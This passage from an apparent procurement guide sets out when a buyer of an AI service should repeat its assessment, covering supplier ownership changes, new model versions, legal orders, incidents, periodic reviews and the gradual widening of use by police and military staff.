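| Change of ownership at any company in the chain | Notice required by the contract; company registers | Exclusion and jurisdiction checks | Continue, unless the law excludes the new owner |
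| New model version | Supplier's notices; version in the logs | Regression, refusal and access tests | Stay on the old version |
| Court ruling, new law or government order | One person follows the cases and official notices | Legal check for every use | Obey the order, and ask in writing about anything unclear |
| Serious incident, at the buyer or another customer | Staff reports; supplier's notices; press | Model and access tests, then the fallback exercise | Suspend the affected use |
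| Wider use | Monthly comparison of the logs with the approved use | The whole assessment, starting with the tier | Block the new use |

Most events require only part of the assessment to be repeated. For example, the headquarters does not have to repeat the test of summarising 830 reports if its integrator is sold to another American company, but a sale to a Chinese owner may end the contract at the legal check, before any other test matters.

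A fixed review date is also necessary, because some changes would otherwise go unnoticed. In the techUK collection, Axiologik says supplier risk is highest six to twelve months into delivery, "when nobody is looking". None of the clients it describes had secured a right to audit their suppliers, and external scans found one supplier's login details circulating among criminals without the client's knowledge. These clients may not be typical, because they had hired a consultancy to look for problems, but a review at six months would catch the same kind of neglect.

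Wider use is the hardest event to notice because it usually starts with someone trying to help. For example, an officer with a backlog uses the service to draft a report on one burglary arrest, it goes well, and within months the whole shift is doing it. The police department can prevent this by having the software block any incident number with an arrest attached. The headquarters can't use a similar check because a summary looks the same whether an analyst files it or a targeting cell acts on it. Its reviewers have to ask recipients how they use the summaries.
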